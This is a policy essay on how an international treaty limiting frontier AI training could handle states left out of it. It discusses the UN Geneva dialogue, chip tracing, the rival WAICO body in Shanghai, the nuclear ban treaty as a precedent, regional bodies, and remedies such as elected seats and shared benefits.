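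The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote an 18-page summary. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw views converging on four points: AI holds great promise if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity; gaps in computing power and skills call for sustained investment; governments must protect human rights, and children in particular; and no single government or company can govern AI alone.

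Governments could accept all four points without limiting any training run. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but also makes it hard to agree on more than the least willing countries will accept. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not yet provided for any after that.

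### Consent to the risk

A UN press release quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity* warned that AI's effects risk "being imposed on most people without their having any say". Having no say matters most when the people deciding have more to gain than the people exposed. Suppose again that a founding state would gain 10 from a more capable system but lose 50 if the system escaped control. It would break even at a risk of about 17 per cent, while a state that would gain only 1 and lose the same 50 would break even at about 2 per cent. If the founders set the limit by their own calculation, they could expose the other state to more than eight times the risk it would accept.

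The excluded governments would not necessarily vote for stricter limits. The UN received over 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva session. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). A conference of all states might therefore spend much of its time on access and aid, and people who worry about losing control of AI might find that their own government did not raise the issue.

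### Ports, inspections and incident reports

Members of a treaty would need records from countries that will probably never train a frontier model. The US State Department is offering money for a platform to record where chips and critical minerals come from as they cross borders. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the platform will start as a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities. Panama and nine others, including the Netherlands, joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, in June 2026.

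Small gaps in chip records matter because a tiny share of the world's chips can be enough for a frontier training run. Incidents can also come to light first in states that a small treaty would exclude, as when Australia reported the breach of its health data portal.

Panama's part in the pilot suggests that members can get some of this help without offering a vote. A government that saw the treaty as an attempt to hold it back would be less likely to give it. Members would also need that government to admit inspectors, since shipping records don't show how the chips are used.

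### Access to AI

WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports a UN panel's finding that many developing countries depend on AI systems they can't build, inspect, audit or adapt. Even governments friendly to the United States lack secure access to American models. Tanner and colleagues report that, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they could keep using American frontier models. Several companies are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable.

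A treaty could make this inequality permanent. If it banned larger training runs for everyone, American and Chinese companies could keep selling the models they had already trained, while a company elsewhere that was a year behind could not legally catch up. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called in Geneva for guaranteed access for developing countries. To provide it, a treaty would have to specify which models were covered, what they would cost, and whether a founding member could cut off access.

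### A rival organisation in Shanghai

Excluded states can also look for another sponsor. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. The agreement describes WAICO as an independent organisation, based in Shanghai, that will work to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Chinese President Xi called it an answer to the Global South in a speech reported in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

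Some participants in a discussion at Brookings, an American think tank, thought WAICO was more for show than a source of clear commitments. They pointed out that no Western country had joined. They also thought few African countries had joined, but Reuters counted ten.

WAICO doesn't yet appear to reject anyone else's rules. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July, so at least one government saw no need to choose between them. A treaty led by the United States would be more open to challenge if it left China out, because other excluded states could turn to WAICO, and China could supply them with models. China would have less reason to use WAICO against a treaty it had helped found. The remaining outsiders could still campaign against the treaty, as Malaysia did over Antarctica, or refuse to share records, but they would have no sponsor as strong as China.

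### The nuclear ban treaty

Excluded states have also tried to write the rules themselves. By 2016 many governments had lost patience waiting for the disarmament promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the General Assembly voted to start new negotiations. In July 2017 a UN conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by 122 votes to 1, with one abstention. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away. The Netherlands took part and cast the only vote against.

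The conference could decide by vote, so no single state could block it, and it finished the text within about four months of its first session. The treaty bans developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state may disarm before joining, or join and then disarm by a deadline. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it or given up a weapon because of it. On the day it was adopted, Britain, France and the United States announced that they did not intend ever to join. They also rejected any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law, and this rejection would help them argue that they were persistent objectors.

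The parties did achieve what they could on their own. The treaty bars them from hosting nuclear weapons or helping anyone acquire them, and it requires them to assist people under their jurisdiction harmed by nuclear tests. Campaigners also use the treaty to press banks and pension funds to stop financing companies that make the weapons.

States left out of an AI treaty could similarly ban frontier training on their territory and refuse to host data centres for it. They might have more influence than the states behind the nuclear ban, because AI companies want customers and building sites abroad, whereas a state can maintain a nuclear arsenal without foreign customers. If 122 states also refused to import AI services from developers that exceeded a limit, those developers would lose a large market, but they could keep training in the United States and China with domestic funding.

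### A coalition of democracies or talks among all

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that governments test frontier models and block those that pose unacceptable risks. Internationally, he again relied on a coalition of democracies. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) replied that a biological weapon or an uncontrolled AI system could harm countries outside the coalition as well as its members.

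Ryan argues that a coalition would struggle with verification and legitimacy. Inspectors need to look wherever the risks are, including in countries whose governments members do not trust, and states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. He notes that developing countries appear only once in Amodei's essay, as recipients of benefits, although weak health systems and cyber defences leave many of them badly exposed. He wants the General Assembly to begin talks on verifying limits on frontier AI, with the most exposed states central to setting standards. Eventually, a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

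His main precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its IAEA inspections, which show that rivals can share an inspection system. But two superpowers wrote the central bargain and kept their own privileges, so the precedent fits a US–China treaty that others may join at least as well as talks among all states.

Slow talks also leave people at risk. Ryan notes that in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the ban on biological weapons, abandoning a decade of work, and he concludes that governments should start designing AI verification early. The episode also shows that one powerful state can end talks that include many others. If AI talks took ten years and algorithms kept improving threefold each year, one server with eight H100 chips could then match what a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP achieves now in about six days. The trend may not last for a decade, but even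 three or four years of delay would allow many more developers to match that result.

Majority voting would prevent holdouts from blocking an agreement, but the outvoted states could stay away, as the nuclear powers did. Ryan's criticism is therefore most convincing against a coalition that excludes China, because the coalition couldn't inspect one of the two leading developers. It is less convincing against an early limit agreed by the US and China, which would protect people in Kenya or Peru even though their governments had no part in it. Those people would still have reason to object to the level of risk the two countries chose.

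### Regional arrangements

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, a study from Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy, recommend against starting with either the superpowers or a single global text. They analysed 327 documents from 2015 to 2024 by the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. A language model did the first round of coding, and the researchers then checked the quotations by hand.

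All four groups prioritized the same ten themes but used different methods. To reduce algorithmic bias, for instance, APEC promotes supervised trials of new rules, while the African Union wants datasets that represent Africans. Turobov and colleagues call this functional equivalence and argue that states can cooperate on shared problems, such as climate adaptation and education, without identical laws.

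Official documents are better evidence of what governments intend than of what they achieve, and themes such as "digital economy" are broad enough for almost anyone to accept. The study also says its "global majority" represents 62 per cent of world GDP, but that is APEC's share, and APEC includes both the United States and China. Above all, different methods can't replace a common limit on frontier training if one unrestrained developer could harm everyone.

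Regional bodies could still do much of the work needed to support such a limit. The African Union could train inspectors for members that can't afford their own, and ASEAN could collect incident reports in local languages. APEC might suit chip tracing, because its members are "economies" and Taiwan already takes part alongside China.

### Partial remedies

| Remedy | Loss it mainly repairs | What remains |
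|---|---|---|
| Consultation before signature | Consent, in part | Founders may reject the advice |
| Elected seats | Consent | Most states have no seat at any given time |
| Shared benefits | Fair shares | Recipients have no say over the risk |
| Dated duty to open membership | Durability | Newcomers inherit the text |

Founders could publish their draft and give every government 90 days to comment, with a duty to answer objections in writing. The UN spent six months on consultations for the Geneva session, so 90 days on a single text seems feasible. The founders could reject the comments, but they would learn about practical problems, such as a clause that accidentally cut off Taiwan's access to chips.

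Elected seats give other states a vote, but only rarely. If ten seats with two-year terms rotated evenly among the 188 UN members that aren't permanent members of the Security Council, each would serve about once every 38 years. A seat would also do little to secure these states' consent if the founders alone set the training limit. The treaty could require a majority of the elected members to approve any loosening of the limit, while leaving emergency tightening to the founders. The states exposed to the risk could then block a looser limit without being able to delay an emergency tightening.

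Shared benefits would appeal to the governments that put capacity-building first. The treaty could promise each party a fixed amount of time on monitored data centres, and no founding state could suspend that access alone. Benefits can also give states a reason to cooperate with inspectors, which would help recover information lost through exclusion. But accepting benefits doesn't mean a state has consented to the danger from frontier AI, since it could receive computing time and still have no influence over that danger.

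The treaty could set a date, perhaps two years after it took effect, when it must open to all states, whether or not the founders had agreed on further terms. An excluded government would have less reason to build a rival organisation if it knew when it could join. It would still have to accept definitions written by others, so the drafters should schedule a review conference soon after the opening date and let new members vote there.

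Two years is too long to wait for port records and incident reports. The founders would need separate agreements with transit countries and data centre hosts from the first day, and could offer those states early access to the shared benefits in return.
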